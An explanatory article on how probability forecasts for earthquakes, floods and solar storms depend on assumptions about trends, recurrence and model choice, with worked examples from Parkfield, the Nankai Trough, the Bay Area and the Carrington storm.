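# How Probability Forecasts Depend on Assumptions about Trends and Recurrence

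## How past events become a single probability

A probability forecast gives the chance that a stated event will happen within a stated period. Governments and researchers publish such forecasts for earthquakes, floods, solar storms, wars and technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human abilities. The public usually sees one figure, the headline probability, without the reasoning behind it. Forecasters cannot measure this probability directly, so they compute it from a record of the past and assumptions about how the past carries over into the future. Different assumptions can produce a very different figure from the same record.

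### The parts of a forecast

The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes and floods, estimated the chance of a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay region at 67% in 1990, 70% in 1999, 62% in 2003, 72% in a 2014 update and 74% in September 2026. These estimates were mostly made to answer different questions, so by themselves they don't show that the danger dipped around 2003 and has risen since.

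The 67% was the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or greater before 2020. The 70% covered a much wider area, from the Pacific to the Sacramento Delta, and the USGS geologist David Schwartz warned against comparing it with the earlier number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chance of Big Bay Area Quake in Next 30 Years Is 70%*. The 62% in USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) was for magnitude 6.7 or greater before 2032, and came from new data and revised theories of how earthquakes occur. The 72% in USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) was for the same magnitude, but with a new model and an end date of 2043. The latest rise occurred because more time had passed without a major earthquake, according to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

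Together, these changes affect nearly every part of a forecast. A forecast needs a definition of the event, here a magnitude and a region, a record of when such events happened, and a the period it covers. It also needs a model of occurrence, which is a mathematical description of how the events arise in time, to turn the record into a rate. Finally, it needs a rule for extending the model past the end of the record. Very often the rule is that nothing changes, and people tend not to notice that they are using a rule. The model in a working forecast is seldom a single equation. *What is the Chance of an Earthquake? (2012)* lists geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical and statistical models, and computer simulations among the ingredients.

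### Three events in 300 years

Suppose a town's chronicle records three destructive floods in 300 years, and the town wants to know the chance of at least one more in the next 30 years. Dividing the number of floods by the number of years gives a rate, written λ, of 3/300, or 0.01 a year.

The simplest model to put this rate into is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Cut the next *t* years into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λt/n of containing a flood, whatever happened in the other slices, so the chance that all of them stay dry is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−λt). The chance of at least one flood is whatever remains:

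P(at least one event in *t* years) = 1 − exp(−λt)

With λ = 0.01 and t = 30, the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the same 26% for a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year over a 30-year mortgage, calculated year by year as 1 − 0.99³⁰.

The 26% estimate depends on the assumptions that the chronicle is complete, the floods are independent, their rate has been constant for 300 years, and the next 30 years will be like the past.

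| What is actually the case | Rate per year | Chance in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 3/300 | 26% |
| The chronicle missed one flood | 4/300 | 33% |
| Two of the three floods belonged to one episode | 2/300 | 18% |
| All three came in the last 100 years, after the river changed for good | 3/100 | 59% |
| Building upstream doubles the rate from now on | 6/300 | 45% |

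All of these departures are plausible. The chronicle shows three floods in every row, so the town cannot tell from the count alone which row applies.

The cases in the last two rows violate stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the events does not change over time. Hydrologists often face this problem. Dams and urban development change how a river floods, according to USGS's *Floods*, so scientists re-estimate flood frequencies when a basin changes. They also re-estimate them when new data come in, and a single huge flood can shift the estimate.

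If the process changes, the forecaster needs a trend, which is a systematic change in the rate or another quantity over time. Projecting a trend requires choosing a functional form, the type of curve to fit. For example, an exponential curve describes growth by a constant percentage, and a logistic curve describes growth that levels off. Technology forecasts usually start from a growing quantity rather than a list of dates, so the choice of curve determines how they extend the model into the future.

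### Why a "100-year event" is not due every 100 years

The average time between events of a given size or larger is their return period, or recurrence interval. In a Poisson process, the return period is one divided by the rate, so the town's floods have a return period of 100 years. This is equivalent to a rate of 1% a year and doesn't mean that floods come at regular 100-year intervals.

The gaps between events vary widely around the average. USGS plots 98 years of floods on the Embarras River in Illinois, where the "10-year flood" came after gaps of 4 to 28 years, averaging about 10. In a Poisson process with a 100-year return period, a given century has a 37% chance of containing no event and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The agency now encourages people to replace "100-year flood" with "1-percent annual exceedance probability," which is clumsier but less likely to suggest that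 floods come at regular intervals.

The timetable reading is wrong because a Poisson process has a flat hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened since the last one. When it is flat, a town that flooded last year and a town that has been dry since 1850 face the same 1%. This is a property of the model and need not hold for every kind of event. In renewal models, the chance of the next event depends on the time since the last one, and the reason given for the Bay Area's 74% only makes sense in such a model. Under the Poisson assumption, ten more quiet years would, if anything, lower the forecast probability. In the flood example, the record would become three floods in 310 years, and the 26% would drop to 25%.

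### Uncertainty inside a model and between models

With only three events, a careful forecaster would give an interval for the rate. For a count of three, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for a Poisson average runs from 0.62 to 8.77 events per 300 years. The same formula then gives a 30-year probability between 6% and 58%.

This is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of λ when the model is assumed to be correct. The interval is wide, but every number in it assumes that floods are independent and occur at a constant rate. If the river changed a century ago, the right figure (59% in the table) lies just outside the interval. The "95%" does not account for this possibility, because it describes how often such intervals would contain the true rate if the model were correct. Doubt about the model itself is structural uncertainty, and an interval computed from a single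 model does not include it.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, attributed the omission to analysts' habit of searching the data for the best model structure, then proceeding as if they had known it all along. His clearest example is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in January 1986 after rubber seals failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F. None of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F, so anyone estimating the risk to the seals had to extend a curve well past the data.

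Draper fitted six models. The data sharply discredited the one with no temperature effect. The other five were practically indistinguishable over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown, so their good fit there gave analysts very little basis for choosing among them at 31°F. At that temperature, their average estimates of the chance of seal erosion in a given joint ran from 54% to 97%. An earlier analysis, using only one of these curves, had produced a 90% interval from 50% to 100%; weighting all six models widened it to 33% to 100%. The launch looked far too dangerous either way.

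The weighting Draper used is the law of total probability. For an event E and a list of models M₁, M₂ and so on, of which exactly one is right,

P(E) = Σ P(E | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ)

To get the overall probability of an event, a forecaster multiplies its probability under each model by the probability that the model is right, then adds the results. Suppose the town gives 70% to the constant-rate model, which puts the chance of a flood at 26%, and 30% to the model in which the river changed a century ago, which puts it at 59%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 59%, or about 36%. Choosing the weights is hard, but a forecaster who publishes only the 26% has in effect given the constant-rate model a weight of 100%. Many headline figures likewise present the probability under one model as the overall probability.

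For years, the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee published one figure for the 30-year chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast. It was 60–70% in 2013 and about 80% by January 2025. Both estimates came from a model that the committee used only for this fault, based on how far three past earthquakes had lifted the ground at a single port. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), reports that later in 2025 the committee revised the figure to "60–90% or higher" and added a second, 20–50%, from the model it uses for other earthquakes. The committee said it could not determine which was scientifically superior, but it preferred to emphasize the higher range for the sake of preparedness. JST cautions against merging the two into "20–90%", which seems right, because a merged range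 is still not a single probability. Calculating one would require weights for the two models, which the committee did not supply.

Summing over more models or scenarios improves a forecast only to the extent that the list covers what might happen. In 1980 a Stanford working group forecast oil prices with ten economic models under twelve scenarios, and its report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Draper calculated that this scenario implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. When he summed over all twelve scenarios, giving the reference one a weight of 0.32 and allowing for ordinary forecasting error, the 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. This was an improvement because it made a price of $13 less improbable, but $13 was still below the new distribution's 1% point of $14.

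Earthquake hazard assessments routinely use a weighted sum of this kind. Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026) object in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that the spread among the models measures only how much their estimates differ from one another. If all the models leave out the same piece of physics, their estimates can be close to one another and all be wrong.

One remedy is to add a term for "none of the above". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write A for "the argument behind the forecast is sound" and X for the event, so that

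P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A published calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues add that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds when the chance of a flaw is tiny. When the doubt is over which model of occurrence is right, as with the Nankai Trough, the chance of a flaw is far higher than one in a thousand, and a moderate published probability can change by tens of percentage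 points.

### What "untested" means

An untested assumption may be one that people could have checked but didn't. For years the Nankai forecast left out the errors in the uplift measurements, until critics complained and the committee redid the calculation.

It can also mean that someone did test the assumption, but with too little data to reject it. The town's three floods give only two complete gaps between floods, and almost any model of timing is consistent with two numbers. Zaccagnino and Sornette describe a similar problem with earthquake models, which often stay in use because no one has formally rejected them. Rejecting them is difficult because the large earthquakes needed to test them are so rare. Success with the plentiful small earthquakes is weak evidence about the large ones. Zaccagnino and Sornette are promoting their own framework, so it is unsurprising that they are impatient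 with existing models, but large earthquakes are indeed scarce.

Some assumptions cannot be checked before the forecast period ends. In 2007, scientists issued an official California forecast that gave the San Francisco area a 63% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in 30 years. That period is only a little more than half over, so *Calendar Time Local Earthquake Forecasts from Earthquake Nowcasts (2025)* validates a new method by comparing its results with that forecast and a later official one, and finds the numbers similar. The comparison is reasonable in the meantime, but two forecasts that share a mistaken assumption would also agree. Even the eventual outcome will provide only limited evidence. If the earthquake happens, it will favour the 63% forecast over a 40% forecast by a factor of only about 1.6.

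## Whether events recur at random or at regular intervals

If earthquakes follow a Poisson process, a fault is as likely to break tomorrow if it broke last year as if it has been quiet for two centuries. Harry Fielding Reid's 1910 study of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake gave geologists a reason to doubt this. Reid argued that the rock along the San Andreas fault had probably been straining for about 100 years before it slipped, so a very long time would probably pass before another important earthquake there. If he was right, a forecast should include the time since the last earthquake, and leaving it out can make the estimated probability far too high or far too low.

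### The two formulas

The Poisson formula from the flood example needs only the rate λ and the length of the forecast window. Writing T for the window, it is P = 1 − exp(−λT). A renewal model also needs t, the time since the last event:

P = [F(t + T) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the probability that the gap between successive events lasts t years or less. The top of the fraction is the chance that a gap ends inside the window, between t and t + T years after the last event. The bottom is the chance that a gap lasts longer than t years, as this one already has. Dividing by it excludes gaps that would have ended by now. USGS's *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR* (the San Francisco Bay region) uses the same formula but defines F as the chance that a gap lasts longer than t, so the equation looks different.

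The Poisson process is the special case F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt). The numerator becomes exp(−λt) × [1 − exp(−λT)] and the denominator becomes exp(−λt), so the fraction reduces to 1 − exp(−λT). This is the only F for which the probability does not depend on the elapsed time t.

For decades, forecasters chose F from the distributions engineers use to model how machine parts fail, such as the lognormal, Weibull and gamma. In *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999) call these distributions "the usual suspects" and object that nobody had a physical reason to prefer any of them for earthquakes.

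### Steady loading with random disturbance

Ellsworth and colleagues proposed deriving F from a simple model of a fault. After each earthquake, a quantity loosely comparable to stress starts at a fixed low level and climbs at a constant rate, while random disturbances push it up and down. When it reaches a fixed threshold, the fault breaks and the quantity drops back to its starting level. The disturbances follow Brownian motion, the mathematics of a particle jittering in a fluid, and the model is called the Brownian passage time model after the time the quantity takes to reach the threshold.

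Two numbers are enough to describe the gaps. One is their mean, μ, which equals the distance to the threshold divided by the loading rate. The other is the aperiodicity, α, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, also known as the coefficient of variation. An α of zero would mean clockwork, and stronger disturbances make α larger. The probability density of a gap of length t is

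f(t) = √[μ / (2πα²t³)] × exp[−(t − μ)² / (2α²μt)]

Adding up this density from zero to t gives

F(t) = Φ[(t − μ) / (α√(μt))] + exp(2/α²) × Φ[−(t + μ) / (α√(μt))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in any statistics package.

Instruments show strain building up smoothly along real faults, without the fluctuations of a random walk. Ellsworth and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the climbing quantity is a formal device. The randomness also has to stand in for uneven stress left by the last earthquake and for changes in the fault's strength and fluid pressure. That is a fair answer, but it means that the physics motivates the model more than it describes real faults.

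Suppose that a fault has a mean interval of 100 years, 90 years have passed since its last earthquake, and the forecast covers the next 30. With α = 0.3, F(90) is 0.418 and F(120) is 0.777, so

P = (0.777 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) ≈ 62%

The Poisson formula, with the same mean interval, gives 26%. Ten years after an earthquake the order reverses. The Poisson figure is still 26%, and the renewal figure is about 0.1%. Other values of α give other answers:

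| Model (mean interval 100 years) | 30-year chance, 10 years after an event | 30-year chance, 90 years after an event |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 26% | 26% |
| Brownian passage time, α = 0.7 | 13% | 37% |
| Brownian passage time, α = 0.5 | 4% | 45% |
| Brownian passage time, α = 0.3 | 0.1% | 62% |
| Brownian passage time, α = 0.2 | below 0.001% | 77% |

Everyone using this table would agree on the average rate of earthquakes. The disagreement is entirely about how regular they are.

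Renewal models differ in how the hazard rate changes once a fault is "overdue". In the Brownian passage time model, the rate is zero immediately after an event, rises to a peak and then settles at 1/(2μα²). With α = 0.3 and a mean interval of 100 years, it settles at about 5.6% a year, compared with 1% in the Poisson model. With a lognormal curve, the hazard rate eventually falls back to zero, while with a Weibull curve for regular events it grows without limit. The curves give similar probabilities until about the mean interval, then diverge for the overdue faults that people most want forecasts for.

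The 2003 forecast of 62% for the Bay region came from five models, including a Poisson model and a Brownian passage time model, which scientists weighted by expert opinion. The results for the whole region ran from about 40% to about 90%, and USGS reports that few of the scientists would have rejected any value in that range.

### The Nankai Trough

Japan's best-known earthquake forecast, for the Nankai Trough, depends heavily on whether earthquakes are assumed to recur at random or at regular intervals. The trough is about 700 km long and marks where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. Great earthquakes have struck there repeatedly since at least 684, most recently in 1944 and 1946. The Earthquake Research Committee counts the last two as one event because they were only two years apart, compared with the century or so between cycles.

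The committee's 30-year probability was 70–80% from 2018 until January 2025, when it became about 80%, according to its secretariat's *On the Long-Term Evaluation of Seismic Activity along the Nankai Trough* (2025). Both figures came from the time-predictable model, which assumes that strain builds up at a constant rate and the fault breaks at a fixed limit. A larger earthquake releases more strain, so the fault takes longer to reach the limit again. If forecasters know how big the last earthquake was, they can predict when the next is due.

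The committee measured each earthquake's size by the uplift of the ground at Murotsu, a harbour on the island of Shikoku. It originally used 1.8 m for the earthquake of 1707, 1.2 m for 1854 and 1.15 m for 1946. The wait after 1707 was 147 years and the wait after 1854 was about 90, so the larger uplift preceded the longer wait. Extending this proportion between uplift and wait to the 1946 earthquake gave an expected wait of 88.2 years, though only two completed waits support the proportion.

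The committee then used 88.2 years as the mean in the Brownian passage time formula. With 79 years elapsed in January 2025, the 30-year probability is 82% if α is 0.20 and 75% if α is 0.24. Both round to 80%. A year earlier, the lower result was just under 75% and rounded to 70%, which is why the previous forecast was "70–80%". The Japan Meteorological Agency's *On the Earthquake Probabilities in the Long-Term Evaluations* (2025) confirms that the wording changed because of rounding and a rise of about one percentage point, not a sudden increase in danger.

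An ordinary renewal model, which uses only the dates of past earthquakes, gave a probability of 10–30% in 2013. The committee put this figure in the explanatory part of its report, not the main text, and updated only the higher figure each year. It kept the method of its first evaluation in 2001 because no established model explained such varied earthquakes, not because it judged the higher figure more scientific.

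Criticism of the uplift data eventually led to a revision. In *Examination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port*, Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano (2024) re-examined the records of the Kubono family, whose members served as harbour officials in the Edo period. They estimated the 1707 uplift at 1.4 to 2.4 m. The estimate depends on how one interprets old measurements of water depth, including which of two kinds of measuring rod the officials used. Nakata and Shimazaki examined the documents independently and defended the original value. Hashimoto and colleagues responded in *Reply to Nakata and Shimazaki's Comment*, and the dispute continues.

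The two models also conflict, because the Brownian passage time model treats every earthquake as the same size and the time-predictable model depends on their sizes differing. The committee's *Long-Term Evaluation of Seismic Activity along the Nankai Trough* (2025) merges the two. In the merged model, the mean wait is proportional to the last uplift, and random disturbances still act on the loading. The uplifts enter as distributions centred on 1.83 m, 1.13 m and 1.02 m, with standard deviations of about half a metre for the two older ones. The merged model produced the higher of the two ranges published in 2025, 60% to 90% or more, and the ordinary renewal model produced the lower, 20–50%. Each range is a 70% credible interval, so even if the model is correct, there is a 30% chance that the right value lies outside it. The committee's *Updated Earthquake Probabilities from the Long-Term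 Evaluations* (2026) repeats both ranges for January 2026.

The ordinary renewal result is itself sensitive to the list of earthquakes. The committee calculated it for five lists:

| Data used | Mean interval (years) | α | 30-year chance from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine earthquakes since 684 | 160 | 0.39 | 8–20% |
| The same without 1605 | 183 | 0.36 | 1–10% |
| The six since 1361 | 117 | 0.20 | 20–50% |
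| The same without 1605 | 151 | 0.34 | 4–30% |
| The last three | 133 | 0.34 | 6–40% |
| The last three, with uplifts (merged model) | 96 | 0.17 | 60–90% or more |

A Poisson process gives about 20% in every row. The committee doubts that the record before 1361 is complete, so it based its published 20–50% on the six earthquakes since then. One of them, in 1605, sent a destructive tsunami along a long stretch of coast, but people in Kyoto hardly felt the earthquake, and it may have come from a different source. Excluding it cuts the central estimate from about 40% to about 20%, which is the Poisson figure. With this record, the time since 1946 therefore makes a noticeable difference to the forecast only if the 1605 earthquake is included.

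The committee says that a proper test of the ordinary model against the merged one would need far more data. It also lists several doubts about the time-predictable idea. A single harbour may not represent a 700 km trough. Small repeating earthquakes elsewhere don't seem to follow the rule. The uplifts imply that Murotsu sinks by about 11 mm a year between earthquakes, but modern surveys measured 5 to 7 mm. On the other hand, one study found that the rule holds back to 684 if 1605 is left out, and simulations can produce similar behaviour by another mechanism. The higher range uses only the last three earthquakes, so it doesn't depend on the treatment of 1605 as the lower range does. It depends instead on uncertain uplifts and on a proportionality that two intervals can barely support.

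### Parkfield

Nobody yet knows which figure for Nankai will look better, but the outcome is known for Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985, William Bakun and Allan Lindh of USGS forecast that the next one would come around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. USGS installed many instruments in the area to record it.

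Five of the six dates fit a regular pattern closely. The exception is 1934, which came only 12 years after 1922. Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as the fifth in the series, arriving about a decade early. They left its date out of the fit but still counted it, so 1966 remained number six. A straight line fitted to the other five dates rises by about 21.7 years per earthquake and puts the seventh at the start of 1988. The five dates lie so close to the line that the standard 95% margin is only about five years either way.

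The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 16 years after the central date.

Two assumptions had made the window so narrow. The first was that the 1934 earthquake could be left out, which removed the main evidence that Parkfield was irregular. With that date included, the same method gives 1983, plus or minus 17 years. That range reflects the scatter much better, although it still ends in 1999. The second assumption was that the earthquakes fit a straight line, which implies a fixed timetable where one early earthquake has no effect on the date of the next. In a renewal process, the wait for each earthquake is measured from the previous one.

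A renewal forecast would have started from the five gaps of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Their mean is 21.8 years and their standard deviation is 7.2 years, so the coefficient of variation is 0.33. Allowing for the small sample, a rough 95% range for the sixth gap extends to about 44 years, or 2010. The actual gap was 38 years. Including it raises the mean to 24.5 years and the coefficient of variation to 0.38. A long series of Poisson gaps would have a coefficient near 1.

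The miss was stronger evidence against the narrow window than against rough regularity, but it counted against both. In a Brownian passage time model fitted to the first five gaps, a wait of 38 years or more has only about a 3% chance. With α = 0.5, which assumes less regular recurrence, the chance is about 8%.

Forecasters had begun to adjust their estimates before 2004. By the late 1990s the fault was a decade past the expected date, and the models, which had agreed fairly well up to about 1988, gave very different annual probabilities. Ellsworth and colleagues estimated the chance of an earthquake at between 1 in 13 and 1 in 10 per year, compared with about 1 in 22 for a Poisson process with the same mean. At 1 in 10 a year, the chance of going nearly six more years without an earthquake, as the fault did, was about even. Jackson and Kagan, who had rejected the idea of recurrence from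 the start, published their own estimate in 1998 in "Parkfield earthquake: not likely this year".

A long quiet period also affects the estimated mean interval. Including this unfinished interval raises the mean, and usually α, because it is evidence that intervals can be long. For the Brigham City segment of the Wasatch fault in Utah, earlier researchers had found a mean interval of 1,282 years, and their figures implied an α of 0.11. Ellsworth and colleagues included the current quiet period and got a mean of 1,476 years and an α of 0.31. Waiting therefore raises the probability because the fault is later in its cycle, but also lowers it because the cycle now looks longer.

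### Testing for regularity

The simplest test of regularity compares the coefficient of variation of the gaps between events with what chance would produce. A few random gaps often look more even than they should, but for a Poisson process the odds can be calculated exactly. Five gaps have a coefficient of variation of 0.33 or less only 1.6% of the time, so Parkfield already looked too regular for pure chance before 2004. The gap that ended in 2004 raised the coefficient to 0.38, but six gaps have a value that low only 1.4% of the time. By this measure, the case against the Poisson model was slightly stronger after the forecast failed than before.

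A second approach compares likelihoods, or how probable each model makes the gaps that occurred. The best-fitting Brownian passage time model makes Parkfield's first five gaps about 47 times as probable as the best-fitting Poisson model does. With the sixth gap included, the factor is 48. Part of this advantage arises because the Brownian passage time model has two adjustable numbers and the Poisson model has one. A common correction for this, the Akaike information criterion, reduces the factor to about 18.

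Neither calculation accounts for how Parkfield was chosen. Seismologists singled it out because its earthquakes looked regular, and among dozens of fault segments a few will look regular by luck. A result with a 1.6% chance is therefore much less surprising than it would be if they had chosen the segment for another reason.

A test based on only a few intervals also has very little power, which is the chance of detecting regularity when it exists. With two intervals, as in the town with three floods, rejecting the Poisson model at the usual 5% level requires the shorter to be at least 90% as long as the longer. With three intervals the coefficient of variation must be below 0.25, and with five it must be below 0.44. If the true α is 0.5, three intervals will meet the threshold roughly one time in four, and five will meet it about half the time. Failure to reject the Poisson model is therefore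 weak evidence for it.

Such results can depend heavily on a single earthquake, as the Nankai record shows. Using the committee's dates, a Poisson process would produce five gaps as even as those since 1361 only about 0.2% of the time. Excluding the 1605 earthquake leaves four gaps and raises the figure to about 4%.

Ellsworth and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in estimating α. They generated artificial earthquake series with a true α of 0.5 to test how well they could recover it. For series of 3 to 10 events, they could not estimate the mean or α with much confidence, and the estimates of α were worse. They concluded that series with only two or three gaps were of little use. Of the published series, 35 had at least four complete gaps, and they added two more with long quiet periods at both ends.

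These 37 series ranged from tiny repeating earthquakes at Parkfield, which recur about once a year, to great earthquakes hundreds or thousands of years apart. The estimates of α averaged 0.44, with a spread of about 0.22 either way. They did not differ systematically with magnitude or type of fault, and their scatter was about what would be expected if every series had an α of 0.5. The researchers proposed 0.5 as a working value. An earlier analysis of another worldwide set had found 0.21. In the 100-year example, using 0.21 instead of 0.5 raises the forecast from 45% to about 75%.

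Pooling the series gives a much more powerful test than any single series. With α = 0.5, fewer than one gap in 400 should be shorter than a quarter of the mean. None of the 147 gaps in the 27 accurately dated series was that short, whereas a Poisson process would have produced about 32 such gaps. Ellsworth had already firmly rejected the Poisson model for recurrent earthquakes like these in a 1995 study of seismicity in central California. For three series from central Japan, with 29 earthquakes in total, USGS reports that the Poisson model fitted significantly worse than four renewal models.

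This is good evidence that a single patch of fault tends not to break again soon after it has broken. But the worldwide collection relies heavily on the San Andreas fault system, as Ellsworth and colleagues warn, and it includes a series only when researchers can recognise the same patch breaking repeatedly. The data also can't yet distinguish between renewal models, so a forecaster can be fairly sure that the Poisson row in the first table is wrong for such a patch but have little idea which of the other rows is right.

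### Gaps and clusters

Researchers can avoid choosing their evidence afterwards by publishing a forecast and then waiting. The seismic-gap hypothesis could be tested this way. It extends elastic rebound from a single patch to a whole section of plate boundary. Under this hypothesis, a section that has gone a long time without a great earthquake is a gap, and should be more dangerous than one that broke recently. In 1979, McCann and colleagues published a map that sorted the boundaries around the Pacific into zones of high, medium and low potential.

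Yan Kagan and David Jackson checked the map in 1991. More than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or greater had struck its zones since it was made, enough for a proper statistical test. The gaps had not been more dangerous than other zones. Large earthquakes had tended to occur where others had occurred recently, and the quiet sections had mostly stayed quiet. Kagan and Jackson rejected the idea that danger rises after a long quiet period, and argued that plate tectonics does not require it. Plate motion fixes the average rate of slip over a very long time, but the slip can come in bursts.

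Stuart Nishenko and Lynn Sykes replied that Kagan and Jackson had counted the wrong earthquakes, because the hypothesis concerned only the very large ones that break a whole section of the boundary. An earthquake of magnitude 7 may break only a small part of a section and leave most of the strain in place, so it neither fills a gap nor is evidence against one. Their point about the physics is reasonable. The dispute also shows why a forecast has to define its target precisely in advance, since judging the map's success depended on a size threshold that people were still debating after the earthquakes had happened.

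Nishenko had by then published a more exact forecast, which gave a magnitude and probability for each of about a hundred segments. Kagan and Jackson tested that too, after five years, and found that far fewer of the specified earthquakes had occurred than the probabilities implied. Five years is a short trial for events that recur over decades or centuries, but the size of the earthquakes couldn't explain the forecast's failure.

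These results are compatible with the regular series that Ellsworth and colleagues collected. A patch of fault that has just slipped may be unlikely to slip again soon, while the stress it sheds makes its neighbours more likely to slip. Over a whole section of plate boundary, the second effect can hide the first. The choice between random and regular recurrence therefore depends on how large an area the forecast covers.

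Worldwide, the dispute has been about whether great earthquakes cluster in time. Three earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more struck between 1952 and 1964, and then none struck for 40 years, until one of magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra in December 2004. Charles Bufe and David Perkins argued in 2005 that this pattern was too uneven to be due to chance. Large earthquakes followed in Chile in 2010 (magnitude 8.8) and Japan in 2011 (about 9). If great earthquakes trigger one another across the globe, the risk everywhere was higher after 2004.

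Andrew Michael, in 2011, and Peter Shearer and Philip Stark, in 2012, tested whether large earthquakes occur at random. They removed aftershocks, which cluster for well-understood local reasons, and compared the remaining large earthquakes with a Poisson process. None of them could distinguish the two. Shearer and Stark agreed that the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above had been at a record high since 2004. But it had been almost as high before, and the rate of somewhat smaller earthquakes was close to normal. Most random sequences contain some feature that looks improbable when someone picks it out afterwards.

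The long quiet period could be due to chance, since five dates placed at random between 1900 and 2011 leave an empty stretch of 40 years or more about 60% of the time. We would expect earthquakes worldwide to look random even if each fault were fairly regular, because merging many independent series with different timings produces something very close to a Poisson process.

Short records are a problem here too, but this time they favor the Poisson model. With only five earthquakes of magnitude 9 in a century, the tests could detect very strong clustering but not moderate clustering. The studies give no reason to raise the global forecast after a great earthquake, but they can't show that the true rate stays constant.

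## How often the largest events happen

Seismologists had five magnitude 9 earthquakes to count when they argued about whether such earthquakes cluster, but the standard index of solar storms, which begins in 1957, contains no storm as strong as the one in September 1859. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the chance of another storm that strong from weaker ones. Pete Riley, of the company Predictive Science, did this in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012) and estimated a 12% chance over the next ten years. Other estimates range from about 0.3% to 18%.

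### From storm counts to 12%

A geomagnetic storm begins when a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun hits the Earth's magnetic field. The storm strengthens a ring of electric current around the planet, which weakens the field at the ground near the equator. The disturbance-storm time index, or Dst, is the hourly average of that change at four observatories, in nanotesla (nT). On quiet days it stays between −20 and +20 nT. In March 1989 it fell to −589 nT, the lowest value since 1957, and the power grid in Québec collapsed.

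The 1859 storm is called the Carrington event, after the astronomer who saw the flare that preceded it. Researchers reconstructed its Dst from a few old magnetic readings, and Riley used −850 nT. Researchers often drop the minus sign, so that a larger number means a stronger storm.

Riley started from 746 storms beyond 100 nT in 45 years, or about 166 a decade. Parrott (2014), in *Analysis of "On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events"*, lists these inputs in a mathematician's check of the paper. Riley assumed that storm strengths follow a power law, in which doubling the strength always divides the number of storms by the same factor. If both axes are logarithmic, a graph of the share of storms above each strength is then a straight line. Riley's line had a slope of −3.2, so

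share of storms reaching x nT = (100/x)^3.2

No storm in the data came near 850 nT, so Riley extended the line well past the 1989 storm. At 850 nT the formula gives 0.00106, or about one storm in 940. Multiplying by 166 storms a decade gives an expected 0.176 storms of Carrington strength per decade. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one such storm in a decade is 1 − exp(−0.176), or 16%.

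This result differs slightly from Riley's 12%. Parrott (2015), in *A second look*, could not reproduce the 12% either, and got 16% or 27% depending on how he read the paper. He had earlier got 78% by taking 3.2 as the slope of the probability density, which is steeper by one than the slope for the share of storms above each strength. Riley's estimate of 1.5% for a storm of 1,700 nT counts against that reading, because with a slope of 3.2 in the formula above, doubling the threshold would lower 12% to about 1.4%.

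Riley (2014), in a talk with the same title as his paper, listed his assumptions: the process is roughly stationary, storms are independent, and the power law holds at least up to the size of the Carrington event. His estimate depends most on the third assumption, because the largest storms in the data are well below that size.

### The other figures in the same paper

Riley also applied the method to the speeds of coronal mass ejections, the clouds of gas that cause the storms. He guessed that the Carrington cloud travelled at 5,000 km/s. A power law with a slope of 3.2 then gave an 85% chance of another such cloud within ten years, which he rejected as "not credible". The slope was much steeper above 2,000 km/s, about 6.1, and using only those faster clouds lowered the chance to 12%, or 8.5% with a different fitting method.

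Parrott called this apparent cherry-picking. Riley did have a reason to treat the fastest clouds separately, since other researchers had found that the power law held between 700 and 2,000 km/s but not above. But the Dst graph also bends downward beyond about 300 nT, and Riley discounted that bend because it contained only six storms. If he had likewise trusted the straight line for cloud speeds, he would have kept the 85%. The two matching results of 12% therefore confirm each other less strongly than they appear to.

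A fourth dataset gave 3%. It consisted of 70 spikes of nitrate in Greenland ice, which some physicists took as traces of protons from solar eruptions between 1562 and 1945. Parrott cites later work by Wolff and colleagues, who found the spike dated to 1859 in only one of 14 ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica and concluded that it was probably a misdated layer of forest-fire smoke. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026) reports no rise around 1859 in chlorine-36, another product of such protons, and uses this absence to set an upper limit on the protons that arrived. A magnetic storm can be extreme without an extreme burst of protons, so neither finding shows that the Carrington storm of 1859 was weaker than previously thought.

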